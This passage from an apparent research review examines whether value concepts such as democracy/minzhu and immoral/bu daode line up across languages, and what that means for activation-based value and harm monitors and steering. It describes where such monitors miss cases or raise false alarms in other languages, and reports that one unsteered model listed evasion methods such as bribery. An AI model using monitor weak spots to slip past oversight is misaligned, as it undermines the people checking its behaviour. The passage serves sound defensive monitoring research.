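Xu and colleagues describe the 12 values as a system rooted in Chinese culture. For this they cite *The Core Socialist Values of the Chinese Dream* (Gow, 2017), a study of a Communist Party campaign. Hu Jintao, then the Party's leader, announced the same 12 values in November 2012, and the Party has since promoted them on posters, on television and in a children's cartoon. *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, supplied the topics for the dilemmas. It also introduced the values in a series of editorials in December 2013, according to *Prospects for China's Democratization*. *Creating a Virtuous Leviathan*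 (Lin, 2019) describes guidelines the Party issued three years later for building the values into the law.

Many of the words also appear in Western political writing, but Gow argues that the Party uses them very differently. In the official account, freedom belongs to the people collectively, and society may limit individual freedom that hinders collective progress. Democracy means taking part in discussion and doesn't include competition for office. The governor's dilemma fits this account of freedom quite well, but many English speakers would probably say that the governor was defending local autonomy.

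A state's list, a culture's values and a language's words are three different things. The list records what the Party wants citizens to uphold. Surveys and observation are needed to learn what people in China actually care about, which may differ from the list. For example, duty to one's parents was among the most frequent themes when Beijing students gave examples of *bu daode* conduct. It isn't one of the 12 values, although Gow finds that the campaign's posters draw on it. Chinese speakers everywhere use the same words, including people in Taiwan and Singapore, whom the Party does not govern.

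The three can still influence one another. Center for Strategic Translation's *Core Socialist Values* describes the list as meant to attach a distinctly Chinese identity to words that cross national borders, such as "justice" and "friendship". If the campaign succeeds, ordinary usage in mainland China will move towards the official meaning. Text from the mainland press would also carry the official meaning into a model's training data, even if ordinary speakers mean something else.

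### What people mean by minzhu

The usual Chinese word for democracy, *minzhu* (民主), combines characters for "people" and "master". In a 2014 survey described in the Los Angeles Times' *Democracy in China?* (2016), almost 60% of more than 4,000 urban Chinese called their country somewhat or very democratic. Most outside observers call it a one-party authoritarian state. This gap could come partly from different beliefs about how China is governed and partly from different meanings of the word.

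*Voices from within* (Yang, Zhou and Chu, 2024) analysed answers to the open question "What does democracy mean to you?" from national surveys in 2015 and 2019, each with more than 4,000 people. About half gave no answer. In 2019, 32% of all respondents mentioned consultation, freedom (especially free speech) or elections, though few mentioned elections. Another 14% described *minben*, the Confucian idea that rulers should look after the people's welfare. About 4% gave authoritarian answers such as "democratic centralism", the Leninist principle that members must all support a decision once the party has made it.

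As with the examples of immoral acts, these answers show what comes to mind first. When the same surveys offered fixed choices, many more people chose elections, though how many depended on the other options. In one 2015 question, choosing leaders in free and fair elections was the most popular of four options. It was much less popular in 2019, when two of the other options were changed to basic necessities for all and clean politics.

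In *Popular understanding of democracy in contemporary China*, Hu (2018) sorted more than 7,000 answers from three earlier surveys and placed 56% of them under political participation that holds the government to account, 21% under freedom and 7% under good economic and social results. Based on these results, Hu argues that the popular meaning of democracy is closer to a universally shared idea than to anything distinctively Chinese.

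But the 56% includes the 19% of answers that said the people are "the masters of the state", an official slogan. Yang and colleagues likewise counted that phrase as consultation. Some of those respondents may have used it to demand a real say, while others may have been repeating what they learned at school. The political economist Yasheng Huang, quoted in China Leadership Monitor, warns that Chinese respondents sometimes treat a survey like an exam with standard answers. Elections and voting made up only 8% of the answers in Hu's data.

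Hu's interviews show more clearly how people use the word. One villager described a plan to let homeless elderly people build houses on a rubbish tip for a fee of 20,000 yuan. Some Party members objected that the elders were too poor to pay that much, and the village lowered the fee to 15,000. "You see, that's quite democratic," the villager said. An English speaker could also call the discussion democratic, but would probably want to know how the village leaders were chosen before calling the village a democracy.

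People may also hold a concept of democracy without using the word. A survey described in The Loop's *Understanding democracy without the 'D-word'* avoided the word and asked about government of, by and for the people. Government by the people was the most popular choice, and those who chose it tended to prefer liberal democracy.

The best evidence for a shared concept of democracy comes from outside China. In *People Consistently View Elections and Civil Liberties as Key Components of Democracy*, Chu, Williamson and Yeung showed 6,150 people in Egypt, India, Italy, Japan, Thailand and the United States pairs of imaginary countries and asked which was more democratic. The countries' features varied independently, so the researchers could measure the effect of each one. Free and fair elections made people 17 percentage points more likely to choose a country than no elections did. Strong civil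 liberties added 16 points and equal rights for women 14, while citizens' obedience to the government made little difference. Elections and civil liberties were among the top three features in all six countries.

So the two words probably overlap in part. Both cover free speech and ordinary people having a say, but competition for power seems less central to *minzhu*, at least in mainland China. It is unclear how much less, because nobody has run the same experiment there and, as *Conviction of Multiparty Competition and Elections among Chinese College Students* argues, direct questions about democracy in China tend to draw socially expected answers.

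Xu and colleagues define democracy as public participation in governance, collective decision-making and involvement in social affairs. The definition mentions neither elections nor competing parties. A direction built from this definition could represent consultation well and still miss much of what Americans or Egyptians look for when they judge whether a country is democratic.

### Why steering can transfer when concepts differ

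This study carried its labels over from Chinese into English, the reverse of the usual route. No English speaker judged whether building the resorts counts as an act of freedom, so success in English shows only that a model can follow the Chinese division of cases in English text.

The opposites also make the languages look more alike. Schwartz's theory is meant to describe values that people everywhere recognise, so a contrast based on it will tend to pick out the parts of a value that people in different cultures readily share. A Chinese speaker asked for the natural opposite of *minzhu* might give an answer that isn't in the dataset, and so might an English speaker asked about democracy.

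Many of the opposites are also plainly bad conduct, such as nepotism, abuse of power and racial superiority. Extreme individualism is the opposite of three of the 12 values. In general terms, the researchers describe the opposing action as putting short-term or personal gain ahead of the value. All 12 directions may therefore share a large component that separates approved conduct from selfish conduct.

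A small calculation shows how such a component could make steering succeed. Write the democracy direction found in Chinese as *g* + *c*, where *g* is approved conduct and *c* is whatever is specific to *minzhu*. Suppose that the model's ratings of the English democracy items rise along *g* + *e*, where *e* is specific to the English word. If *c* and *e* are both at right angles to *g*, steering changes the English ratings in proportion to

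(g + c)·(g + e) = g·g + c·e

Let *g* have length 3, and *c* and *e* length 1. The effect is 9 + 1 = 10 if the specific parts are identical, 9 if they are unrelated, and 8 if they point in opposite directions. Steering would appear to transfer well in all three cases.

Nobody has measured how large this component is in real models, but it could raise scores in Xu and colleagues' steering tests. Their rating question shows only the approved action, so a direction that made a model more likely to agree with any proposal would raise the score. Their second measure avoids this by showing both actions, but it counts support for the action labelled A. If the approved action always came first, a preference for the first option would also raise the score.

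Tests on other datasets have a similar problem. Steering made models' answers to 371 questions from FLAMES, a Chinese safety benchmark, more harmless on all four values tested. In one example, a user asked how women selling sex in karaoke bars escape inspection. The unsteered model listed methods, including coded language and bribery. After steering towards Chinese values, it refused, appealed to the law and a "harmonious and stable social order", and suggested reporting crimes to the police. A stronger general tendency to refuse would have improved the score just as much as a better grasp of the rule of law.

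On ValuePrism, an English dataset about values, steering Qwen3-8B improved accuracy for five of the seven values tested. Accuracy for democracy fell slightly. One would expect a drop if the Chinese direction for democracy mostly represented consultation and approved conduct, but a single small drop is weak evidence.

There is also evidence that the values are partly separate inside models. *Following the Whispers of Values* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the same group, looked for neurons, the individual units of a network, that responded mainly to one of the 12 values. The researchers switched off each value's neurons and measured support for all 12. The targeted value was usually among the four with the largest drops. This is a lenient test, since a value picked at random would pass one time in three. Justice and the rule of law affected each other especially strongly.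 The result suggests that models represent more than general approval, but it doesn't show that the value-specific parts match across languages.

### Results that would tell the explanations apart

Xu and colleagues could run a similar test by steering with each of the 12 directions found in Chinese on the English items for all 12 values. In the calculation above, the patriotism direction would also raise the ratings of English democracy items by about 9 if its specific part were unrelated to democracy. If the democracy direction raised those ratings no more than the other 11 did, the transfer would be generic. Subtracting the average of all 12 directions from each one would sharpen the comparison by removing most of *g*. The effects in the three cases would then be about 1, 0 and −1 instead of 10, 9 and 8.

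Researchers could also write cases in which democracy and kindness conflict. In one such case, a village assembly debates the elders' building fee and votes to double it, while the head of another village abolishes the fee without asking anyone. The second village would probably score higher on a direction for approved conduct, but the first should score higher on a direction for democracy in either language.

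Passing both tests would show that the direction represents something about democracy in particular, but not whether it represents *minzhu* or the English concept. To find out, researchers could use the method of Chu and colleagues and vary the features independently. They could describe one county where the ruling party appoints officials who consult residents at length, and another where rival parties compete in free elections but the winners consult nobody until the next vote. Without seeing the researchers' labels, native Chinese speakers would say which county is more *minzhu*, and native English speakers would say which is more democratic.

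The results would support a shared concept only if the two groups judged such cases alike and the direction found in Chinese predicted the English speakers' judgments about as well as a direction built from English speakers' own examples. If the groups disagreed and each direction predicted the judgments of its own language's speakers, the concepts would overlap only partly. If the groups disagreed but both directions predicted the English speakers' judgments, the model would probably be applying the English concept to Chinese text. In that case, even a dataset written in Chinese would not have produced a Chinese direction for *minzhu*.

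## Xinku le and the argument that some concepts have no faithful translation

Mandarin speakers say *xinku le* (辛苦了) to acknowledge someone's effort. Translators often render it as "good job" or "worked hard", but it also fits situations where those phrases would sound odd. A manager can say it to staff who have stayed late, colleagues can say it to each other, and a customer can say it to a delivery driver. Speakers can also use it ironically, perhaps to someone who has done nothing all day.

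In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) use this phrase to argue that some concepts have no faithful mapping into another language. They reject what they call the translation-isomorphism assumption, which holds that every concept in one language has an equivalent in the other and that translating there and back preserves the meaning. This assumption is close to the idea of a universal concept inventory. If Hsieh and Lian are right, better translation cannot remove every mismatch between a value word and its usual equivalent.

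Hsieh and Lian place themselves between the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that translation is indeterminate in general, and Wierzbicka, who thinks that all languages share the same semantic primes. They expect translation problems mainly with certain kinds of expression, including honorifics, conversational formulas such as *xinku le*, words whose meaning has shifted over the centuries, and evidentials, which are grammatical markers of how a speaker knows something.

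### A word as a cloud of uses

A word's activation depends on the surrounding text, so Hsieh and Lian represent a concept by many activations instead of one. They would collect sentences containing *xinku le* from a given period, run them through a multilingual model, which they call the encoder, and record the activation at the phrase in each sentence. The resulting set of points is the phrase's usage cloud:

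Φ = {x₁, x₂, …, x_K}

Here K is the number of sentences, and the cloud's centre, μ, is the average of the K points. Similar uses should lie close together, so Hsieh and Lian expect the cloud for *xinku le* to have separate regions for the manager, the colleagues, the customer and the ironic speaker. They expect no such regions in the cloud for "good job".

To compare the two clouds, they consider maps, written τ, that send each point of the first cloud to a point of the second. A faithful map has to meet two conditions. First, it must send the centre of cloud A to within a small distance ε of the centre of cloud B:

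‖τ(μ_A) − μ_B‖ < ε

Second, it must roughly preserve the order of each point's neighbours, from nearest to farthest, with the average change in rank below a tolerance δ. Hsieh and Lian use ranks because activations tend to bunch together in some directions, which can alter distances for reasons unrelated to meaning.

A map can meet the first condition and fail the second. In the invented example below, the first number represents the speaker's position relative to the listener and the second represents sincerity. The English phrase varies only in sincerity.

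| Use | *Xinku le* | "Good job", after mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Manager to staff | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Between colleagues | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Customer to worker | (−3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Ironic | (0, −3) | (0, −3) |

The two clouds have the same centre, (0, 0). In Mandarin, the manager's use is 3 units from the colleagues' use, 5 from the ironic use and 6 from the customer's. After mapping, it is 4 units from the ironic use and 0 from both the colleagues' and the customer's, so the customer's use has gone from farthest to joint nearest.

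### When a pair counts as unalignable

One bad map proves little, because another might do better. Hsieh and Lian call a pair of concepts unalignable if no map meets both conditions. In symbols, a pair is unalignable if

min over τ of max(centre error / ε, order error / δ) > 1

Suppose that ε is 0.5 and δ is 2. One map has a centre error of 0.1 and an order error of 3. Dividing these by ε and δ gives 0.2 and 1.5, so the map breaks the order condition. Another map has errors of 0.8 and 1, which give 1.6 and 0.5, so it breaks the centre condition. If every other map also breaks at least one condition by more than a negligible amount, the pair is unalignable.

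Whether a pair is alignable depends on the tolerances. If δ were 4 instead of 2, the first map would pass and the same pair would be alignable. Hsieh and Lian don't propose values for ε or δ, or explain how to compute the ranks, so two researchers could apply the definition to the same data and disagree.

Passing the test would not prove that two expressions mean the same thing either, because the definition compares only the shapes of the clouds. Suppose the cloud for "good job" had four regions of its own, for praise of children, athletes, colleagues and pets. A map might preserve the order of neighbours but match the manager's thanks with praise for a pet. Someone would still have to check that the matched regions contain corresponding uses.

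Hsieh and Lian describe three ways a pair can become unalignable. In one, a language marks a social or grammatical distinction that the other lacks, as when a translator moves from a language with many honorifics to one with few. They present *xinku le* as a case of this kind.

A word's meaning may also change so much over time that no single translation fits every period. In classical Chinese, *qing* (情) mainly meant the facts or true state of a situation, but today it means feeling or affection. The clouds for its ancient and modern uses may not align, even though the word and the language are the same.

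In the third case, the two languages organise a whole area of meaning differently, and the target cloud keeps only some of the source cloud's dimensions. Hsieh and Lian give no worked example, but *immoral* may fit this case, since Chinese divides its meaning among several words.

Speakers can still explain a concept that has no single-word equivalent. In *Translating the Untranslatable*, Bremerman, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sorted difficult cases into 13 types and produced 18,200 English translations of Spanish and Japanese sentences, using a language model and examples from human experts. Bilingual readers ranked seven versions of each sentence they saw and, on average, preferred those with an added explanation, such as a note that *sobremesa* is the time people spend talking at the table after a meal. An unalignable pair is therefore much less of a problem for someone who can add a sentence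 than for someone who only replaces one word with another.

### What a difference in means leaves out

Hsieh and Lian do not apply their definition to value monitors, so its relevance to them is an inference. A difference in means uses only the centres of the positive and negative examples, so two languages can have the same centres, and therefore the same direction, even if their examples are arranged differently around them.

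In the example above, suppose that the negative texts have their centre at (0, −2) in both languages. The direction is then

v = (0, 0) − (0, −2) = (0, 2)

in Mandarin and in English, so the cosine between the two directions is 1. On this direction, the manager's, colleagues' and customer's uses all score 2 and the ironic use scores −6. The score contains no information about the speaker's position, which is what separates three of the four Mandarin uses. That might not matter to a monitor for gratitude, but it would matter to one for respect between people of different rank.

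The same could happen with a value word. One language might treat loyalty to a relative and loyalty to an employer as quite different, while another treats them as much the same. If the averages coincided, the two directions would match perfectly, and comparing them would miss the difference. This failure is harder to notice than the mismatch between *immoral* and *bu daode*, where killing and spitting make the two words' directions differ.

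Research on steering supports the general point. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, point out that steering by a difference in means moves every activation by the same amount. This is ideal if the positive and negative activations have the same bell-shaped spread and differ only in their centres, but activations for one concept often form clusters that depend on context. Adjusting the shift to the nearby clusters controlled the models' behaviour better than using a single shift.

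There is also evidence that meanings have a shared centre and internal structure across languages. In *Meaning Contracts*, Godoy Ortiz (2026) wrote sentences for 40 meanings, such as "hot", in English, German, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. Some sentences were exact translations of each other, while others expressed the meaning more freely, such as "It has a very high temperature" for "hot".

In all four models, exact translations were closest together on a distance measure that gives extra weight to directions in which activations usually vary little. Freer wordings of the same meaning were farther apart on this measure than sentences about different subjects. In some layers, sentences with the same meaning had the highest cosine similarity after the strongest overall patterns were removed, however freely they were worded.

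The close match between exact translations may help explain why directions transfer so well when researchers translate a dataset and keep its labels. Freer wordings spread widely, which suggests that such datasets miss many of the ways people express a concept. But the study used simple meanings and did not test whether the spread has a different shape in each language, as it must for Hsieh and Lian's argument to hold.

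### The missing measurements

Hsieh and Lian have not yet scored any pair by their definition, so they report no result for a moral term or even for *xinku le*. Their diagram of its four regions is schematic, and a second figure uses synthetic points. They describe test questions on how people use expressions in context but have not yet run the evaluation.

The contrast between *xinku le* and "good job" is therefore a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt its simplest form. English speakers also say "good job" ironically, and managers say it to staff. If an English passage makes clear that a customer is thanking a driver, the activation at "good job" may carry that information even though the phrase does not. The English cloud could then have the regions that Hsieh and Lian expect it to lack.

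Hsieh and Lian instead offer mostly evidence about whole languages. They cite an earlier test in which Gemini-2.5-Flash translated ten sentences per language to and from English in 204 languages. Language family and the amount of available text predicted translation quality about equally well, while writing system was not a significant predictor. They take this as a sign that structural differences between languages matter. But families also differ in how much text they have, and the test analysed the two factors separately, so it cannot show how much family matters on its own.

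They also cite scores on linguistics olympiad puzzles, which contain all the information needed to solve them. Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 0.55 on Indo-European languages and 0.29 on Papuan ones. Hsieh and Lian suggest that Papuan languages may be further from the structures the model has learned best. Yet the model scored highest, at 0.70, on isolates (languages with no known relatives), which fits that explanation poorly. Neither test examines a particular concept, so neither can show that honorifics or value words are harder to translate than other words.

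### Yami neurons in nine models

Hsieh and Lian also predict that unalignable concepts will leave a trace inside models. A model may represent something that researchers can detect but cannot use to change its behaviour. They call this the representation–intervention gap and define it as

gap = detection accuracy − effect of intervention

with both terms scaled from 0 to 1, and accuracy measured above chance. A value near 1 would mean that a probe detects the concept very well but that acting on the model's representation of it does almost nothing.

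Their case study concerns Yami, also called Tao, an endangered Austronesian language of Orchid Island, Taiwan. The Tao population is about 5,000. They used nine multilingual models with 3.3 to 32 billion parameters, and first compared how often each neuron fired on text in different languages. Of the 11 comparison languages, the three closest to Yami were Austronesian in every model. In Qwen3-4B, for instance, Yami had a cosine similarity of 0.89 with Cebuano and 0.77 with Mandarin.

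The models may mostly be grouping languages that are rare in their training data, rather than languages from the same family. When the comparison included more low-resource languages from outside the family, Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa were about as close to Yami as the Austronesian languages were. Across 16 languages, distance from Yami had a correlation of 0.88 with the logarithm of the amount of text available.

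The researchers then tried to use language-specific neurons to improve translation between Yami and Chinese. They further trained three versions of each model on about 24,500 pairs of Yami and Chinese texts. In one version, the only neurons that could change in part of the network were those most specific to Yami, at most 1% of the total. Another version limited changes in that part to a random set of neurons of the same size, and the third had no such limit.

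Training only the Yami neurons had no clear benefit over training randomly chosen ones. The average gain was 0.29 points, with an interval from −0.82 to 1.24, on BLEU, a 0–100 score for overlap with a reference translation. Unrestricted training scored 3.75 points higher than training only the Yami neurons, and did better in all nine models. Training neurons chosen for Filipino, for a group of Austronesian languages or for English also had no demonstrated advantage over training random ones. Those comparisons are less informative because the models had trained on Yami paired with Filipino or English, and many then scored zero when translating from Yami into Chinese.

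Hsieh and Lian caution that a null result from nine models does not show that the chosen and random neurons are equally good. Every version also trained the network's attention components, which may have produced much of the improvement and hidden a difference between the two sets of neurons. The selection method may find neurons that indicate which language is present rather than neurons that help to translate it, and other methods might succeed.

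The study also bears only indirectly on the claim about concepts. It tests whether language-specific neurons help with translation in general, and doesn't compare words that should be easy to translate with words that should be hard. It doesn't compute the gap either, because it uses the similarity between languages instead of a probe's accuracy.

Similar gaps appear for ordinary concepts even without translation. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, studied 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models. Probes often found directions that had little effect on the output, and the most effective direction for a concept changed with the context. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. So a gap is weak evidence that a concept is untranslatable.

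A better method can also narrow the gap between detection and steering. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to directions that strongly affect a model's later computation, median steering performance improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The gap is a problem for developers who plan to respond to a warning by steering the model, but not for those who only measure activations.

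### The encoder and the "more data" reply

A usage cloud consists of one encoder's activations, so the same pair of expressions may be alignable in one model and unalignable in another. Hsieh and Lian consider this an advantage, because they want to diagnose particular encoders. It also suits monitoring, where the developer needs to know about one particular model. But it weakens their broader claim that unalignability is a structural property of certain concepts, because switching encoders can change the result even if the speakers and their words stay the same.

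A poor encoder could even make two languages look more alike. If a model has learned too little Mandarin to separate the uses of *xinku le*, its activations for the phrase won't form distinct regions, so mapping them to another language can't lose the distinction. Training a model to give translations similar activations, as with the version of XLM-R that Hämmerl and colleagues used, could also hide real differences.

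More data or a better model might remove the mismatch that Hsieh and Lian describe. They cite work by Vulić and colleagues that attributed much of the mismatch between languages' word vectors to the amount of text and the training method. Scarce data also explains much of the poor transfer of value directions. Hsieh and Lian doubt that more data alone will be enough, but they say their evidence does not settle the question.

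They predict that models will translate informal text between English and Mandarin worse than formal text, because informal speech depends more on social distinctions. Such a gap could help to distinguish a real difference in usage from scarce data, which would not easily explain it because both languages have plenty of informal text online. Slang and missing context might explain it, so the comparison would need texts of similar difficulty.

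A more direct test would collect real uses of *xinku le* and "good job" from matching situations and have native speakers label who was thanking whom and whether the speaker was sincere. Researchers could then compute the clouds in a series of increasingly capable models and find the best map in each. If the ordering error shrank towards zero as the models got better at separating the labelled uses, the "more data" reply would be right for this pair. If the error levelled off well above zero, Hsieh and Lian would have their first measured example.

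## How a value monitor can handle concepts that only partly overlap

A developer who runs a monitor today has to handle partly overlapping concepts such as *immoral* and *bu daode* without knowing whether better models will remove the mismatch. The easiest remedy is to define the concept more clearly. Other remedies require native speakers, a threshold for each language, or people to review disputed cases. With any of these remedies, the developer still has to decide whose concept the monitor should follow.

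### Writing the contrast down in components

The name of a value doesn't define well what a monitor should detect, so the developer should first write down what counts as a case. For an honesty monitor, that could be "the assistant says something it has reason to think false, in order to make the user believe it". The developer then decides separately what to do when only the falsity, the disbelief or the intent is present. Asking native speakers to judge each part is more informative than asking them for the closest word to *lie*. The description should also name the opposite of what the monitor detects.

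In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue that descriptions of what a message does should carry over between languages better than lists of harmful words. Their example is "don't tell your mum about our chats". An unknown adult who sends this to a 13-year-old is isolating the child, while an older sibling who sends it may be planning a surprise. Because the words are identical, only the sender, the recipient and the rest of the conversation can distinguish the two cases. The argument is plausible but untested, because they know of no public dataset with such pairs of messages for grooming, coercion or scams in any language. Sabadin and Harding work for a company that builds systems of this kind.

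*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that breaks behavior into 23 elements, such as making a threat, building trust and discussing tax. A small network detects these elements in a model's activations as the model writes, and written rules combine them. One rule flags a conversation as a tax scam if the model both threatens someone and discusses tax. The rules are separate from the detector, so a developer can change what the monitor flags without retraining anything.

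Components do not entirely solve the translation problem. American and Chinese ratings of incivility hardly correlated, so "uncivil" would be a poor component unless the developer split it further, perhaps into making noise, leaving dirt and ignoring the people nearby. However, Rozenfeld and colleagues found that very narrow components make the rules unwieldy, while broad ones bring back the false alarms that the rules were meant to prevent.

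### Native labels and disputed cases

Speakers of each language should judge the same cases using their own word, and the answer options should include one such as "wrong, but this isn't the best word". The developer should keep the percentages as well as the majority's answer. When 56% of Beijing students call stealing *bu daode*, a label of 0.56, unlike "yes", shows that the students disagreed.

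Sabadin and colleagues calculated how many cases such a test needs. If the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 cases per language give an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate is 10 percentage points higher. Detecting a five-point gap takes about 800 cases per language. Each value needs that many cases to measure misses and the same number again to measure false alarms.

Testing one value in two languages takes 800 cases, with 200 of each kind per language. If five people judge each case and spend 30 seconds on it, the work takes about 33 hours, which most developers could manage. At the same rate, 20 values in 50 languages would take almost 17,000 hours, so a developer will have to choose the values and languages where a mismatch would do the most damage.

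Asking language models to answer for native speakers would be cheaper but unreliable. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international value surveys to 12 models, varying the wording and the random seed. In 49 of the 117 usable model-question pairs, answers varied more across wordings and seeds than between models. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, about the distance between some countries. Survey answers differ from judgments about words, but a model this sensitive to tone is a poor substitute for speakers.

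*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on English safety questions translated into five Indian languages and concluded that translated tests are a necessary first step but not sufficient. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) computes one refusal direction from literal translations and another from culturally adapted ones, then measures the cosine between them. Developers could use this as a check, since a low cosine would indicate that literal translations miss part of how people express the concept.

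Even with native labels, a test of only clear cases is too easy, so the developer should include cases on which the groups disagree. One way is to have both groups judge several hundred acts, keep those where their answers differ by at least 20 percentage points, and add some clear cases for comparison. If the concept is lying, the acts should include false statements the speaker believes and true statements the speaker thinks are false.

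New participants should then relabel the chosen cases, because the largest gaps in any first round are partly due to chance. Sabadin and colleagues show that if ten languages all have a true error rate of 10% and the developer tests 100 cases in each, the best and worst measured rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average.

The negative cases should resemble the positive ones. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harm probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful.

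### One direction, several directions or weighted components

A developer can use these labels to compare three designs. The third column uses the two-feature example, in which Beijing students apply their word to spitting more often than to killing.

| Design | What a new group of speakers must supply | Order of killing and spitting for Beijing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled direction | Some examples for the pool | Wrong, unless the pool is mostly Chinese | Hides disagreement between groups |
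| One direction per group | Enough examples to estimate a whole direction | Right | Needs a lot of data and must know the user's group |
| Component directions with separate weights | Enough judgments to estimate a few weights | Right | Fails if a component is missing |

Pooling training data across languages is the easiest design to extend, since the developer just adds examples in more languages and retrains. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a harm probe trained on English with one trained on ten languages, using 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples per language. It tested both probes in four models, with 100 prompts per language. Training on ten languages raised AUROC in 19 of the 40 combinations of model and language and lowered it in 21, with an average change of −0.006. It improved results in nine of the ten languages for Mistral but in only one for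 Qwen3.

The study gives little reason to expect that training a probe on more languages will fix it, but it is weak evidence that this can't work. Neither version of the probe worked on these prompts, and the AUROCs after retraining ranged from 0.355 to 0.557. The prompts mixed English with the other language, and results might differ for text entirely in Swahili or Chinese. The labels came from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rather than native speakers. With 100 prompts, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least about 0.06, and 30 of the 40 changes in AUROC were smaller than that.

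Separate directions are worth adding only if the groups' directions differ, and for plain harm they may not. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) computed a harm direction for each of several languages in one multilingual model. The Indian languages' directions had a cosine of about 0.95 with each other and 0.90 with the English direction. A developer who replaced one harm direction with six similar ones would gain little. Separate directions are easier to justify for a word like *bu daode*, where the human evidence suggests a larger difference.

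Running many directions at once also increases false alarms. Suppose a monitor has ten group directions, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, and flags a conversation if any of them crosses its threshold. If their errors were independent, the monitor would flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of harmless conversations. The directions overlap, so the true rate would be lower, but still above 1%. A developer who knows the user's group can avoid this increase by using only that group's direction.

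Weighted components need much less labeled data from each new group than training a new direction does. In a model whose activations contain 4,096 numbers, a new direction requires estimating all 4,096, while a combination of five components requires estimating only five weights. The developer can train the component probes once, on plentiful data, and use each group's scarce labels only to estimate the weights.

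GAVEL's results suggest that component probes are practical. Rozenfeld and colleagues used 300 examples per element, and the detector added less than 1% to the time Mistral-7B took to generate each token. The AUROC was at least 0.98 for all nine kinds of misuse they tested. They trained the detector on English, yet it caught 86% to 98% of violations in Spanish and Mandarin, with false-alarm rates of at most 2%. But on ordinary English conversations, the false-alarm rate was 0.8% for one collection and 8.8% for another.

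A language model wrote the conversations about misuse, so the test shows that the elements are readable in three languages, but not that speakers of those languages would write the same rules. GAVEL also combines its elements with "and", "or" and "not" rather than with weights, so a rule could set the upper limit on harm that *bu daode* seems to require. But neither rules nor weights can make up for a missing component, such as respect in the Mongolian case.

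### Making the languages more alike inside the model

A developer might instead train the model so that translations have more similar activations, hoping that one English probe will then work in every language. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025) found a drawback to this approach in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Alignment*. They applied four such training methods to a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic.

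One test used academic and professional questions that should have the same answer in every language. The other used questions about local facts and customs, where the right answer depends on the place. The emergency number, for example, isn't 911 everywhere. On average, the four methods raised accuracy on the first test by 0.3 to 2.3 percentage points, but all four lowered it on the second, by as much as 3.4 points.

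Some of the local knowledge remained, since steering the model towards local answers at a later layer recovered part of the loss without hurting general knowledge. But the most strongly aligned models responded less to this steering, and Han and colleagues conclude that some of the loss is permanent.

They tested answers to factual questions, not probes or value words, so the result applies to monitoring only by inference. If training moves the model's representation of *bu daode* towards that of *immoral*, an English probe will score better on Chinese text with carried-over labels, but the model will lose information that a probe with native labels would need. A developer who trains a model this way should run the native test before and after training.

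### Measurement invariance as an analogy

The three levels of measurement invariance can also help a developer find which part of a probe fails in a second language. The comparison is only an analogy, and the table shows how the levels correspond.

| Level | For a questionnaire | For a probe | Remedy if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions belong together | The same components are readable | Better data, a better model or new components |
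| Metric | The loadings are equal too | The same weights predict native labels | Separate weights |
| Scalar | The intercepts are equal too | The same threshold works | Separate thresholds |

A developer checks the first level by training each component probe in one language and testing it in the other, with negative examples that resemble the positive ones. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, the English harm probe had an AUROC of only 0.561 on such a test in Amharic. If a probe can barely detect its component, changing the weights or threshold cannot fix that.

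A more capable model may not help in every language either. Sabadin and colleagues tested three content-safety models on hate speech without slurs, mixed with harmless text that resembled it. Averaged over nine languages, the AUROC rose from 0.65 for the smallest model to 0.81 for the two larger ones, but in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, it stayed between 0.54 and 0.59.

For the second level, the developer fits one set of weights to both groups' judgments and a separate set to each group's, then compares how well they predict judgments held back from the fitting. For the students' answers about killing and spitting, the separate weights would predict better than the shared ones even if a model represented harm and incivility identically in both languages.

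The harm directions in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* suggest a milder problem of this kind. The average difference between harmful and harmless text was 37.4 long in English and 22 to 25 in the Indian languages. Suppose harmless texts have the same average score in every language, and the developer sets the threshold 18.7 above that average, halfway along the English difference. Harmful English texts will then clear the threshold by 18.7 on average. If the cosine between the English and Indian-language directions is 0.90, harmful texts in the Indian languages will average about 20 to 22.5 above the harmless average, so many of them will fall below the threshold.

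For the third level, the developer keeps the weights and compares false-alarm rates at a single threshold.

The analogy has limits. A loading describes how a person's trait affects an answer, whereas a probe's weight describes how a developer combines measurements to imitate people's labels. Sühr and colleagues write that if a test works differently in two groups, either the test is flawed or the trait is different in those groups. With a probe, a third possible explanation is that the model learned one of the languages badly.

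### A threshold for each language

A small shift in scores can greatly change the number of false alarms. Suppose that harmless English texts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If harmless texts in a second language score half a standard deviation higher, the same threshold is 1.83 standard deviations above their mean and flags 3.4%. A million harmless texts in that language would produce about 34,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

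The next table adds harmful texts that score 3 points above the harmless ones in every language, with the same spread. The AUROC is 0.98 in all three rows.

| Mean score of harmless texts | False alarms | Harmful texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (English) | 1.0% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 88% |
| −0.5 | 0.2% | 57% |

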